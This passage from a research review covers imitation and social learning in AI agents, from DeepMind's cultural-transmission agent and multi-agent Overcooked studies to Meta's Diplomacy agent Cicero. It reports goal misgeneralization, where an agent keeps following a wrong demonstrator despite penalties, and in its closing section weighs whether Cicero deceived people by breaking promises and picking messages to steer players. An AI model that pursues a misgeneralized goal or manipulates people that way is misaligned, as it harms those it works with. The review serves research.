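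It is less clear exactly what the agent remembers. It may have learned an order of colors, such as red, blue, green and yellow, or a path through particular places. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the expert disappears while keeping the color order the same. An agent that remembers the order should go to the new positions, and one that remembers a path should go to the old ones. They did not run this test, so the results show that the agent can reproduce a route, but not that it understands the rule behind it.

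### New worlds, games and experts

*Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* reports that the best agent reached a cultural transmission value of 0.85 in the probe tasks with four spheres in an empty world. The best agents had never trained on four-sphere games or with human demonstrations. The value was lower for five spheres.

As with 0.75, different combinations of following and remembering can produce 0.85. If the expert scores 20 and the agent earns nothing alone, the agent could score 20 with the expert present throughout and 14 when the expert leaves halfway, with 10 of those 14 points coming from the first half and 4 from the second. It could also score 17 in both conditions, which would mean perfect recall of a slightly imperfect performance. The separate recall test shows that memory contributed, but we can't tell how much from the single number.

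In a broader test, the researchers kept a scripted expert present for 900 steps, hid it for another 900, and divided the agent's total score by what the expert earned in its 900 steps. An agent that follows the expert perfectly scores 1 if it then forgets what the expert did, and 2 if it remembers perfectly. This measure is similarly ambiguous, because an agent that earns half as much as the expert both before and after the expert is hidden also scores 1.

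The agent could follow the expert and remember its demonstration in most of the worlds tested, including some with settings up to 20 percent outside the training range. It did worse as the worlds got larger. When both the terrain and the obstacles were much more complex than in training, the agent could still follow the expert but could no longer remember the demonstration. The DeepMind team thinks larger worlds may require more training and a larger memory, because demonstrating the whole cycle takes more steps.

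The number of spheres had a similar effect. The agent remembered every type of five-sphere route, including those that cross themselves several times. It also did well in four-sphere games and in six-sphere games whose routes don't cross. In six-sphere games with many crossings, it could follow the expert perfectly but remembered the route less well.

The researchers also made the expert's movements partly random, which the agent had never experienced in training. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the agent could work out and remember the route with up to 30 percent noise. At 50 percent, it could still succeed by following the expert while the expert was present. Above 50 percent, the expert's behavior was too erratic to be useful. The expert was still heading for the right spheres despite the noise, so the agent could tolerate it without having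 to judge whether an expert is trustworthy.

All these tests use the same kind of task. Bhoopchand and colleagues expect similar methods to work for other tasks that involve a repeated sequence of choices, such as cooking, but they list several conditions that GoalCycle3D meets. The first reward is easy to find, mistakes can be undone, the task needs no fine motor control, and the correct order doesn't change during an episode. Training also needs a competent expert that the agent can see and that the developers can hide whenever they choose. The developers could script such an expert for GoalCycle3D, but this would be much harder for a task that nobody knows how to program.

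### The neuron that signals the expert's presence

Bhoopchand and colleagues also looked for social information in the agent's memory. They recorded the 512 memory units over 200 episodes in which the expert disappeared at random times, then trained a simple classifier to detect the expert's presence by learning a weight for each unit. For agents trained with the attention loss, a few units together received more than 90 percent of the total weight. The activity of the most important one, which the researchers call the social neuron, changed sharply when the expert left. The agent trained without the attention loss had no such units.

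The researchers then replaced the activity of the social units with random values, and in a separate test did the same to all the other units. They measured the effect on the classifier's accuracy, not on the agent's behavior. Like the probes in the Overcooked experiment, these tests show where the memory holds the information, but not whether the agent uses it.

Bhoopchand and colleagues write that the social neuron "encapsulates the notion of agency", which is more than the evidence supports. The agent's scanner already labels other players as players, and the classifier only had to detect whether one was present. A neuron could signal another player's presence without representing what that player wants, knows or intends to do.

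The agent's success doesn't require such a representation either. It has to keep track of the expert, follow it and remember the route, which it could do without predicting the expert's next move or attributing a goal to it. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) supports this possibility with simulations. Agents searched for rewards, either alone or while observing an expert, and then continued without the expert. Those that relied on simple social cues acquired flexible internal representations of their environment without inferring anything about the expert's mind. Bhoopchand and colleagues leave open whether their kind of training could produce agents that imitate based on another agent's beliefs, desires and intentions.

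## When the imitating agent copies mistakes and how copying could be selective

In the two-action task, every correct cycle that DeepMind's imitating agent completed went in the direction its expert had shown. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the expert's direction was random in each task, so a built-in preference for one direction cannot explain the result. But both directions are correct, and the test counts only correct cycles, so it doesn't show what the agent does when the demonstration is bad.

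### Trials with a wrong demonstrator

Bhoopchand and colleagues also paired the agent with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order for the first half of an episode and then disappeared. The agent followed the wrong route and kept repeating it after the bot had gone, despite the penalties. In another episode, the bot took the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent followed it on both.

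The researchers show one episode of each kind, which establishes that the agent can behave this way but not how often it does. They don't find the behavior surprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues tested the same agent more systematically. They placed it in worlds of 32 by 32 meters with obstacles and five spheres, and paired it with an expert, a bot that acted at random, or an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The partner stayed visible throughout, and they ran each pairing with 100 random seeds. When paired with the anti-expert, the agent kept following it and scored far worse than a random policy would.

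Under the game's rules, competence can make a player's score worse. A player that enters ten correct spheres earns 10. If it follows an anti-expert into ten spheres instead, it earns 1 for the first and loses 1 for each of the other nine, for a total of −8. Shah and colleagues note that doing nothing or acting randomly would usually earn 0 or 1.

The agent's own rewards gave it the information it needed to notice the problem. In a five-sphere game, three penalties are enough to work out the whole order. Suppose the correct cycle is A, B, C, D, E, and the anti-expert goes from A to C, then to E, then to B. Each penalty means that the two spheres are not neighbors in the cycle:

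- C is not next to A or E, so its neighbors are B and D.
- E is not next to C or B, so its neighbors are A and D.
- A and B each still need a neighbor, so they must be next to each other.

A player that reasoned this way would have a score of −2 after the third penalty and could then earn 1 for every further sphere. Shah and colleagues wanted only for the agent to follow at first, notice the negative reward, and then explore for itself.

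### Whether following has become the agent's goal

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in a new situation but its behavior there fits some other goal. When they flipped the agent's observations vertically, it got stuck in one place, which doesn't count because it was a failure of ability. With the anti-expert, the agent still moved skillfully through a world full of obstacles, but it was imitating a demonstration when it should have been visiting rewarding spheres. The bot was always right during training, so the two goals coincided and even a correct reward could not favor one over the other.

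The agent can also be described as merely relying on a cue that was reliable in training. That description is largely compatible with the definition, which requires only that the agent's behavior can be described as competent pursuit of the goal, not that the agent represents a goal internally or wants anything. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a more demanding notion, internally represented goals, which covers learned reward models and any representations that play a similar role. The anti-expert experiment doesn't show that the agent has such a goal.

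Whether the agent meets the capability part of the definition is also debatable. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little more training would quickly make it perform the task well, but they report no such training for this agent. Bhoopchand and colleagues had deliberately kept the agent from learning to find the order by itself, and it could not solve the task alone. Perhaps it followed a bad guide because it had no better way to look for reward, though it could still have stopped entering spheres.

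The episode in which the bot went wrong halfway is better evidence on this point. By then the bot had shown the agent the correct order for 900 steps, and the agent normally repeats such a route from memory if the bot disappears. It could have relied on memory here too, but it still followed the bot. The rival description also fits this result, because a visible bot had never been wrong in training and following it over memory had never put the agent at a disadvantage.

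Activity inside the agent's network suggests that the agent gives more weight to the expert's presence than to its own rewards. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes a "goal neuron", a memory unit that becomes active when the agent enters a sphere. A penalty weakened this activity when the agent was alone, but not when the expert was present. The evidence comes from a few plotted episodes, and the paper does not show that the unit influences what the agent does.

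An experimenter could separate the two descriptions by letting the agent learn the order and then sending the bot to an empty corner, far from any sphere. The agent should go along if following has become an end in itself, but stay with the spheres if it uses the bot as a clue to which one comes next. The experimenter could also retrain the agent briefly with bots that are sometimes wrong and see how soon it learns to stop following them. Learning this quickly would fit an agent that had followed only as a means to reward, but the retraining might also change the agent's goal instead of revealing it.

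### A path, an order or an aim

The agent might remember the expert's path, the order of the spheres, or what the expert was trying to do. Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed, but did not run, a test in which the spheres move when the expert disappears. This test would not distinguish remembering the order from remembering the aim, because an agent that had memorized a list of colors would go to the new positions just as readily as one that understood the expert's purpose.

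A failed demonstration could test whether the agent copies the bot's visits or infers its aim. Suppose the bot visits the red and green spheres, heads for blue, finds its way blocked, and goes on to yellow. An agent that copies the visits would leave out blue, while one that had inferred the aim would try to reach it. The agent's tolerance of noisy experts doesn't show which it does, because those experts still visited the right spheres.

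Two later studies ran tests similar to the moved-spheres test. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners searched a 10-by-10 grid with four reward sites worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. They spent ten episodes with an expert, then ten without. In one experiment, the program swapped the values of two sites when the expert left. Some learners had been moving towards the expert's position, and others had raised their estimates of the value of actions they saw it take. Within each group, some also learned a map of which moves lead where.

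Performance fell at first for almost all the learners, and most for those that had moved towards the expert without learning a map. Those learners had also done badly after the expert left even when nothing else changed. All the learners with a map recovered. None of the learners had represented the expert's aim, so an agent could adapt to moved goals without representing it. However, the learners still received rewards after the swap and kept learning from them, so the experiment measures recovery more than what they remembered when the expert left.

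The other study, *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), trained successive generations of agents to visit goals in a fixed order. In one version, the goals changed position in every episode, so the agents cannot have learned just a single path. These agents learned the order over a whole training run, with plenty of reward of their own, but an agent that has seen only one demonstration may still remember a path rather than the order.

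### When to copy and whom to copy

Selective social learning means deciding when to copy, whom to copy and when to explore alone. Copying is most useful when mistakes made while exploring are heavily penalized. Ndousse and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong tiles in GoalCycle and found that agents did not come to rely on experts when there was no penalty.

An agent can also use its own recent rewards to decide whether to copy. In *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (2022), people looked for high-scoring places in a game alongside bots whose scores they couldn't see. A bot that had stopped moving had probably found a good place. People tended to copy these bots, but only when their own scores were not good. DeepMind's agent lacks this kind of check, since it keeps following a bot even when it loses points by doing so.

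Choosing whom to copy is easier if the learner can tell how well others are doing. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2022) trained an agent to find a good strategy for learning from its neighbors in a cooperative game. Without guidance, the agent learned to focus on common and successful behavior and to balance copying with learning by itself. Its strategy earned a higher average payoff than the traditional rules they compared it with. In *Peer Learning* (2023), agents that start from scratch suggest actions to one another, and each can decide whether to trust a peer's advice in future.

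A skilled demonstrator may still be a poor choice to imitate if it pursues something the learner doesn't want. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) studies how people choose to imitate others whose preferences resemble their own. It notes that imitation learning in robotics typically assumes a single possible demonstrator, so the learner never has to choose whom to imitate. Representing many possible demonstrators in detail also takes effort, and *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation* (2023) weighs that effort against the extra reward from choosing a good one.

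Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, address a case in which the learner sees what others do but not what they earn. The task is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. The other agents may be experts or beginners, may choose at random, or may want something different. The learner evaluates them with two quantities. One is the entropy of an agent's estimated policy $\pi$, which measures how unpredictable its choices are. The other is the policy's divergence from a reference policy $p_0$, which lets the learner compare the agent's behavior with its own experience:

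$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a), \qquad D = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

A made-up example shows why it helps to have both. Suppose the learner estimates from its experience so far that options A, B and C have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 of being the best.

| Observed agent | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always chooses C | 0 | 3.00 |
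| Chooses at random | 1.10 | 0.42 |

An imitator that used only divergence to choose whom to copy would slightly favor the random agent, from which it can learn nothing. If it used only entropy, it could not distinguish the agent that always chooses A from the one that chooses C, which may be incompetent or have different preferences. Only the agent that always chooses A scores well on both measures.

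Mirzaei and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best policy. In simulations, it identified useful agents even when others acted randomly or poorly, and it outperformed learning alone even when no expert was present. A bandit problem has no map, no sequence of moves and no route to remember, so it is unclear whether the same measures would work in a world like GoalCycle3D.

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training their agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives. Shah and colleagues tried a similar remedy in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. Agents trained on the normal levels learned to run to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. When the training levels put the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level, the agents learned to go for the coin wherever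 it was. Shah and colleagues warn that developers have to anticipate which kinds of variety will matter. Now that imitating agents are known to copy mistakes, unreliable experts are an obvious kind to include.

### Training with noisy experts over several generations

Cook and colleagues also trained agents with imperfect experts, but their aim was for agents to improve on their predecessors, as people do when they inherit knowledge and add to it. An agent can't do this if it only copies, or if it ignores its predecessors and has to start from nothing.

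In their *in-context* method, a generation lasts for one episode, and agents pass on what they have learned while their weights stay fixed. The agents first train alongside an "oracle" that has access to the full state of the task. The researchers corrupt this information by an adjustable amount, so the oracle pursues a goal but sometimes gets it wrong. Each episode has $K$ trials of the same task, numbered from $k = 0$, and the probability of seeing the oracle at any step is

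$$p_{\text{obs}} = 1 - \frac{k}{K - 1}$$

With four trials, the probabilities that the agent can observe the oracle are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so it has to act alone in the last trial. After training, there is no oracle, and each new generation observes members of the previous one. In the navigation task, the program picks the agent that did best in its last trial and resets its memory to the start of that trial, so it can demonstrate what it had learned by then.

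The *in-weights* method treats a whole training run as one generation. Each new network starts from random weights and trains in a world with the previous generation, which it sees less and less often as training goes on. This method needs no oracle, since the first generation has only untrained agents to observe. Neither method adds an attention loss or a reward for copying.

Cook and colleagues count accumulation as successful only if

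$$R_T(\text{generation } G) > R_{G \cdot T}(\text{one lifetime})$$

where $R_T$ is the return after a lifetime of length $T$. The last of five generations, for example, has to beat a single agent that has learned for five times as long.

The experiments used three tasks. In Memory Sequence, agents predict the digits of a hidden sequence, gaining or losing 1 for each guess. Goal Sequence is a 7-by-7 grid world based on GoalCycle, but its sequence doesn't repeat, so agents always have more to discover. In the third task, agents look for a short route through a set of cities without knowing where all of them are.

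The in-context agents outperformed single-lifetime learners in all three tasks. In Memory Sequence, they also did better than the noisy oracles they had trained with. In the task of finding routes between cities, the routes became shorter over the generations, but the comparison with single-lifetime learners is weaker because Cook and colleagues left out the single agent trained on longer episodes, which made no meaningful progress. In Goal Sequence, scores usually dipped in the last trial or two. Cook and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents still relied somewhat too much on demonstrations.

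Unlike in ordinary imitation learning, better demonstrations did not always produce better learners. In Memory Sequence, agents trained with very accurate oracles accumulated less, which Cook and colleagues attribute to excessive reliance on others. If the oracle was too random, agents didn't learn to use other agents at all. The best oracles for Goal Sequence were also imperfect but more accurate, probably because finding and following another agent is harder to learn. These results support Bhoopchand and colleagues' explanation of their own agent's failure. But an oracle that makes occasional mistakes is still worth following most of the time, and Cook and colleagues did not test their agents with an anti-expert.

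In-weights accumulation also worked well. In Memory Sequence, agents that had learned from one earlier generation beat a single agent trained for as long as five generations. In Goal Sequence, accumulation beat a single run as long as four generations. In the cities task, agents beat the five-generation single run after two generations but improved little after that.

Some of this advantage comes from starting each generation with a fresh network rather than from culture. A network that trains for a long time can settle too early on what it learned first. Cook and colleagues tested this in Memory Sequence by resetting the last layers of a single agent's network during training. Resetting helped, but combining it with accumulation gave higher returns than either did alone. The comparison also counts one lifetime per generation, although each generation has several members. In Goal Sequence,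 the program chose the best member for the next generation to learn from, a selection step that a single agent doesn't get.

Memory Sequence is more informative about whom agents copy, because each agent could observe the whole previous generation. In the in-context version, the program listed the earlier agents in order of performance, which gave the learner a strong hint. In the in-weights version, a new network started with no information about what the order meant and had to learn from its own rewards which agents to imitate. Accumulation still worked, but Cook and colleagues do not report which agents the learners copied.

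### How errors could accumulate

A chain of learners can also pass on mistakes. Suppose a learner that observes a correct route picks up a wrong one with probability $e$, and a learner that observes a wrong route corrects it with probability $c$. If $p_g$ is the share of correct routes in generation $g$, then

$$p_{g+1} = (1 - e)\,p_g + c\,(1 - p_g)$$

If everyone starts with the correct route, $e$ is 5 percent and nobody corrects anything, only about 60 percent still have the correct route after ten generations. If learners correct half of the wrong routes they see ($c = 0.5$), the share with the correct route settles at $c/(c + e)$, or about 91 percent. In the episode with the wrong demonstrator, DeepMind's agent did not correct the bad route it copied, so a chain of such agents might pass on wrong routes as reliably as correct ones.

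Cook and colleagues' agents can correct errors because they also explore and learn from their own rewards. Choosing the best performer, as the program did in Goal Sequence, removes many errors before the next generation can see them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a population in which bad demonstrators are as visible as good ones.

More recent studies suggest that the conditions for accumulation don't arise everywhere. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), newcomers did about as well without experts as with them, so there was little for one generation to pass to the next. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) builds on the work of Cook and colleagues but replaces demonstrations with conversation. It turns language-model fine-tuning tasks into lessons in which a student model learns to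 use feedback in ordinary language, sometimes on problems that are incompletely specified at first. Like an agent following a bot, the student has to decide how far to trust its teacher.

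## How well learned agents predict and play with humans

A live partner may step aside, change plans or give up on an agent that keeps getting in the way, which the recorded expert in DeepMind's imitation tests could not do. With a live partner, playing well, predicting what the partner will do, and using that prediction to change what the partner does are separate skills. For example, a cooking agent that works fast and stays out of the way is a good partner even if it doesn't predict what the person next to it will do.

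### Self-play agents in a kitchen with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the Overcooked-AI game to test whether agents trained by self-play can work with people. A soup needs three onions and 20 steps of cooking. A cook then has to put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns both players 20 points. The game has five standard kitchens, and these three matter most here:

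- In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a loop and collide unless they go the same way.
- In Counter Circuit, one cook can make soup alone, but passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.
- In Forced Coordination, the cooks are in separate rooms and neither can deliver a soup alone.

Carroll and colleagues argue that self-play suits competition better than cooperation, where a partner's mistake hurts both players. Suppose one plan earns 8 if the human does their part and 1 if they don't, while a safer plan earns 4 either way. If the human does their part with probability $q$, the first plan earns $1 + 7q$ on average, which exceeds 4 only when $q$ is above 3/7. An agent that has only played with copies of itself will in effect assume $q$ is close to 1.

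To give an agent more realistic expectations, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen. They trained two networks to imitate the players, each on half of the games. The first network was a training partner for a reinforcement-learning agent. The second, the "human proxy", stood in for people in simulated tests. Self-play agents did far worse with the proxy than with copies of themselves, and the agent trained with the first network did much better with the proxy than they did.

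The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and an agent trained in a population of other agents (p < 0.01). It clearly beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two kitchens.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt and the proxy doesn't. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup kept to one route even when someone was blocking it, and people learned to keep clear. So some of these teams' reward came from the humans' ability to predict the agent.

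Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each policy predicted people's moves. The imitation networks did reasonably well and the self-play policies did poorly. But a decent predictor didn't guarantee good play. In the two kitchens where the researchers could test a planning program, it worked well with the proxy when it planned with an exact copy of the proxy, but it got stuck in loops when it planned with the other imitation network.

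### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied set of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, starting from different random weights so that they can settle on different conventions. Keep three versions of each: untrained, half as good as the final version, and fully trained.
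2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent with them, choosing a partner at random for each episode.

Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

In the study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. They earned a bonus of 10 cents per dish, which averaged $6.74 in total and works out to about 3.4 deliveries per game across all types of agent. Teams with an FCP agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with a self-play agent, a population-trained agent or an agent trained with a human model (p < 0.001 in each case). Participants also preferred FCP to all three, though its lead over the human-model agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

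Training with less skilled partners was essential to FCP's performance. In simulated 540-step games with a human proxy, FCP teams made 10.6 deliveries, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. People in the study stood still much of the time, which fully trained agents rarely do, so an agent trained only with experts has little experience with partners who behave this way.

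Human data may still be useful despite FCP's success. Strouse and colleagues trained their human model on half of a data set with only five games per kitchen. They suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work better than either alone.

FCP also assumes that the partner wants what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human player who wanted to make tomato soup in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. The FCP agent added onions anyway, which produced worthless mixed soups. Its training partners differed in skill and convention, but they were all trained to maximize the same reward.

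### Unfamiliar conventions or unfamiliar situations

An agent may fail with a stranger because the two follow incompatible conventions, or because the stranger's behavior creates a situation the agent has never seen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tried to separate these causes. They trained agents by self-play but started the episodes from situations that had come up when independently trained agents played together. The agents never trained with an unfamiliar partner, so they could not learn a stranger's convention.

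In Forced Coordination, the gap between an agent's score with a copy of itself and its score with an independently trained partner fell from 61 points to 8. In Counter Circuit it fell from 104 to 44, and in Coordination Ring from 118 to 71. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations and that the game is a poor test of coordination. That seems right for Forced Coordination, but more than half of the gap remained in Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to agree on a direction.

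These experiments used only artificial partners, but the explanation also fits how agents behave with people. When a person leaves plates on several counters, some of the older agents stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. They can make soup but did not encounter a kitchen in that state during training.

Carroll and colleagues suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, since it might learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did this with a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different kitchens. Their agent, CEC, trained only by self-play for 3 billion steps.

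Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people to play with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. CEC had not trained in either kitchen, yet it did significantly better with people than FCP agents that had trained in the kitchen being tested (p < 0.001). It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. But people rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and CEC collided with them less often. A version of CEC with extra training in the test kitchen received significantly better ratings than both E3T and FCP.

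The researchers suggest that CEC scores lower when the human plays badly because it adapts to its partner. An agent that largely ignores its partner would not lose points this way, at least in kitchens where one cook can do everything.

### Ignored offers of help

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured how much people and agents actually cooperate. They counted cases in which one player's action makes possible a later action by the other. In symbols, action $a_j$ by one player enables action $a_i$ by the other if

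$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i)$$

where $\text{add}(a_j)$ is what becomes true because of the first action and $\text{pre}(a_i)$ is what has to be true before the second. Putting an onion on a counter, for example, makes it possible for the other player to pick it up. A handover counts as constructive if the item ends up contributing to the goal and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

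The study recruited 36 people, including five for a pilot. They played with agents trained by FCP and three later methods (COLE, MEP and HSP) that also create a population of partners and then train an agent with it. The table shows averages for Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and Forced Coordination, where it is necessary. "Ignored" is the share of the human's attempted handovers that the agent did not take up.

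| Agent | Circuit: reward | Constructive handovers | Ignored | Forced: reward | Constructive handovers | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, teams that earned more reward also cooperated more (a correlation of 0.81). In Counter Circuit the correlation was only 0.19, so reward there is a weak indicator of teamwork.

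The 98 percent for FCP probably overstates how often its agents refused help. Any usable item on a counter can count as an attempted handover, and a person may put down an onion just to free their hands. Even in Forced Coordination, agents ignored more than a third of these attempts. But FCP agents accepted most handovers when soup couldn't be made without one, and almost none when they could work alone. If accepting an onion rarely increased an agent's reward in training, training would have done little to teach it what the gesture means.

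### More deliberate variety in training partners

Later methods try to cover more of the conventions people might follow. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced one such method, CoMeDi, and tested four agents with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, an expert human partner averaged 3.25 with these participants, and only the CoMeDi agent scored significantly higher (p = 0.045).

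Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create variety by penalizing training partners for approaching certain states of the game. With $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ as the set of penalized states, a partner's reward is

$$\tilde{R} = R - \alpha \sum_{\tilde{s} \in \tilde{\mathcal{S}}} \frac{1}{\lVert s' - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the state the partner has just reached, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A partner that loses points near the left side of a loop, for example, will learn to go around the right. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, without knowing which states carry a penalty.

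Some states are essential, such as the one in which a cook picks up a dish, and penalizing them produces useless partners. The program therefore chooses a state to penalize with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta \, \Delta V)$, where $\Delta V$ is the loss in expected reward from penalizing that state and $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. When $\beta$ is 1, a state with a loss of 3 units of reward is about twenty times less likely to be chosen than one with no loss.

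In one-minute games with 40 people, this method had the highest average score in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth coordination. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment but used the official versions of the other methods. Rankings also vary between studies. In Kang and colleagues' main comparison using artificial partners, FCP beat CEC in three of the four kitchens, whereas CEC had beaten FCP in Jha and colleagues' tests.

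The agent also learned to predict its partner's actions, but this helped relatively little. In Counter Circuit with artificial partners, removing the prediction lowered the score from 168 to 142, which is within the variation between training runs. Removing the penalized partners lowered it to 38. Evidently, an agent can become a good partner mainly by training with enough different partners.

### Why self-play misses human conventions in Diplomacy

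Cicero, which Meta tested in 2022, relied much more on explicit predictions of what people would do. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their moves at the same time. They often need one another's support to advance, but nothing forces them to keep promises.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, explain that the guarantee self-play offers in two-player zero-sum games disappears when players can cooperate. One group of players might treat an undefended border as a sign of trust and another as an invitation to attack, and nothing in the rules or rewards leads self-play to the convention people use, even with more computing power.

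Meta's researchers had already run into this problem with a self-play agent that was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, even when nobody could send messages.

### How Cicero predicted human moves

The researchers started with records of 125,261 online games and trained a network to imitate the players. For each player $i$, this network gives a probability $\tau_i(a)$ for every possible action $a$, based on the board and the conversation. Imitation alone was unreliable, partly because the network could pick up accidental associations between words and moves. Cicero therefore assumed that players also try to do well. Its planning method, piKL, predicts that player $i$ will choose a policy $\pi_i$ that maximizes

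$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\Vert\, \tau_i)$$

The first term is the player's expected value given everyone else's policies, $\pi_{-i}$. The second is a penalty for departing from the human imitation policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The calculation runs in rounds, and in each round the probability of an action is proportional to

$$\tau_i(a) \, \exp\!\big(Q_i(a)/\lambda\big)$$

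where $Q_i(a)$ is the action's expected value against the latest predictions for the other players. The program averages the results over the rounds.

Suppose the imitation network expects an ally to support Cicero with probability 0.8 and to attack with probability 0.2, but attacking is worth 1 more to the ally. In a single round, the predicted probability of an attack depends on $\lambda$ as follows:

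- With $\lambda = 10$, it is 0.22, close to the imitation network's estimate.
- With $\lambda = 1$, it is $0.2e/(0.8 + 0.2e)$, or about 0.40.
- With $\lambda = 0.25$, it is 0.93, because the ally's self-interest dominates.

Cicero handled other players' lies in the same way. It gave a promise less weight in its predictions if the sender stood to gain by breaking it, but had no separate step for judging whether a message was honest.

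Cicero's planner also accounted for what each player knew. If Cicero had arranged an attack with an ally, it predicted the victim's moves from its conversation with the victim, who didn't know about the arrangement. The designers built in this limited way of accounting for another player's ignorance.

Cicero still used self-play to learn how valuable a position was, but the same penalty kept its play close to the human records.

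### What the dialogue added

Cicero wrote its messages with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, trained further on the 40,408 games that included conversations. Before Cicero wrote to another player, its planner chose a move for each of them. For the recipient, it chose the move that was best for Cicero among those the player might plausibly make. The language model then wrote a message to fit both moves.

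Experts rated messages in 126 situations, before Cicero's filters had removed any of them. The table shows the percentage that met each standard.

| Information given to the language model | Consistent with the game | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62 | 76 | 21 |
| Conversation and game state | 84 | 83 | 29 |
| Conversation, game state and planned moves | 87 | 93 | 37 |

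The replies also changed Cicero's predictions. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. If England agreed, Cicero put the probability that England would withdraw at 85 percent and pulled back its own fleet. If England replied with hostility, Cicero put the probability of an attack at about 90 percent and attacked first. If England agreed but also asked France to leave two territories exposed, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies on guard.

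Cicero used its predictions to try to influence people. It estimated how a draft message would change everyone's policies and discarded drafts that would make its planned move less valuable. In 127 test situations, experts preferred the accepted messages to the discarded ones 62 percent of the time, modestly above the 50 percent expected by chance.

Cicero's planning covered only the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how a message might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game.

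### Results in the online league

Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiation rounds. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent. Its six opponents shared the remaining 74.2 percent, so they averaged 12.4 percent each, less than half of Cicero's score. An equal share among seven players is 14.3 percent, and Cicero earned about 1.8 times that.

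Cicero used both its planner and its dialogue in all of these games, so they don't show how much of its success came from persuasion. Nguyen, in a survey in the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, cites a later study in which language-model agents consistently outplayed people at Diplomacy but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. That suggests good tactics may account for much of such agents' success.

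### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Whether it still deceived them is disputed and depends partly on what counts as deception.

The design did discourage direct lies. When Cicero wrote about the current turn, its message was based on the move it intended to play at that moment. But it recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and it was free to abandon an earlier promise. Its final choice maximized

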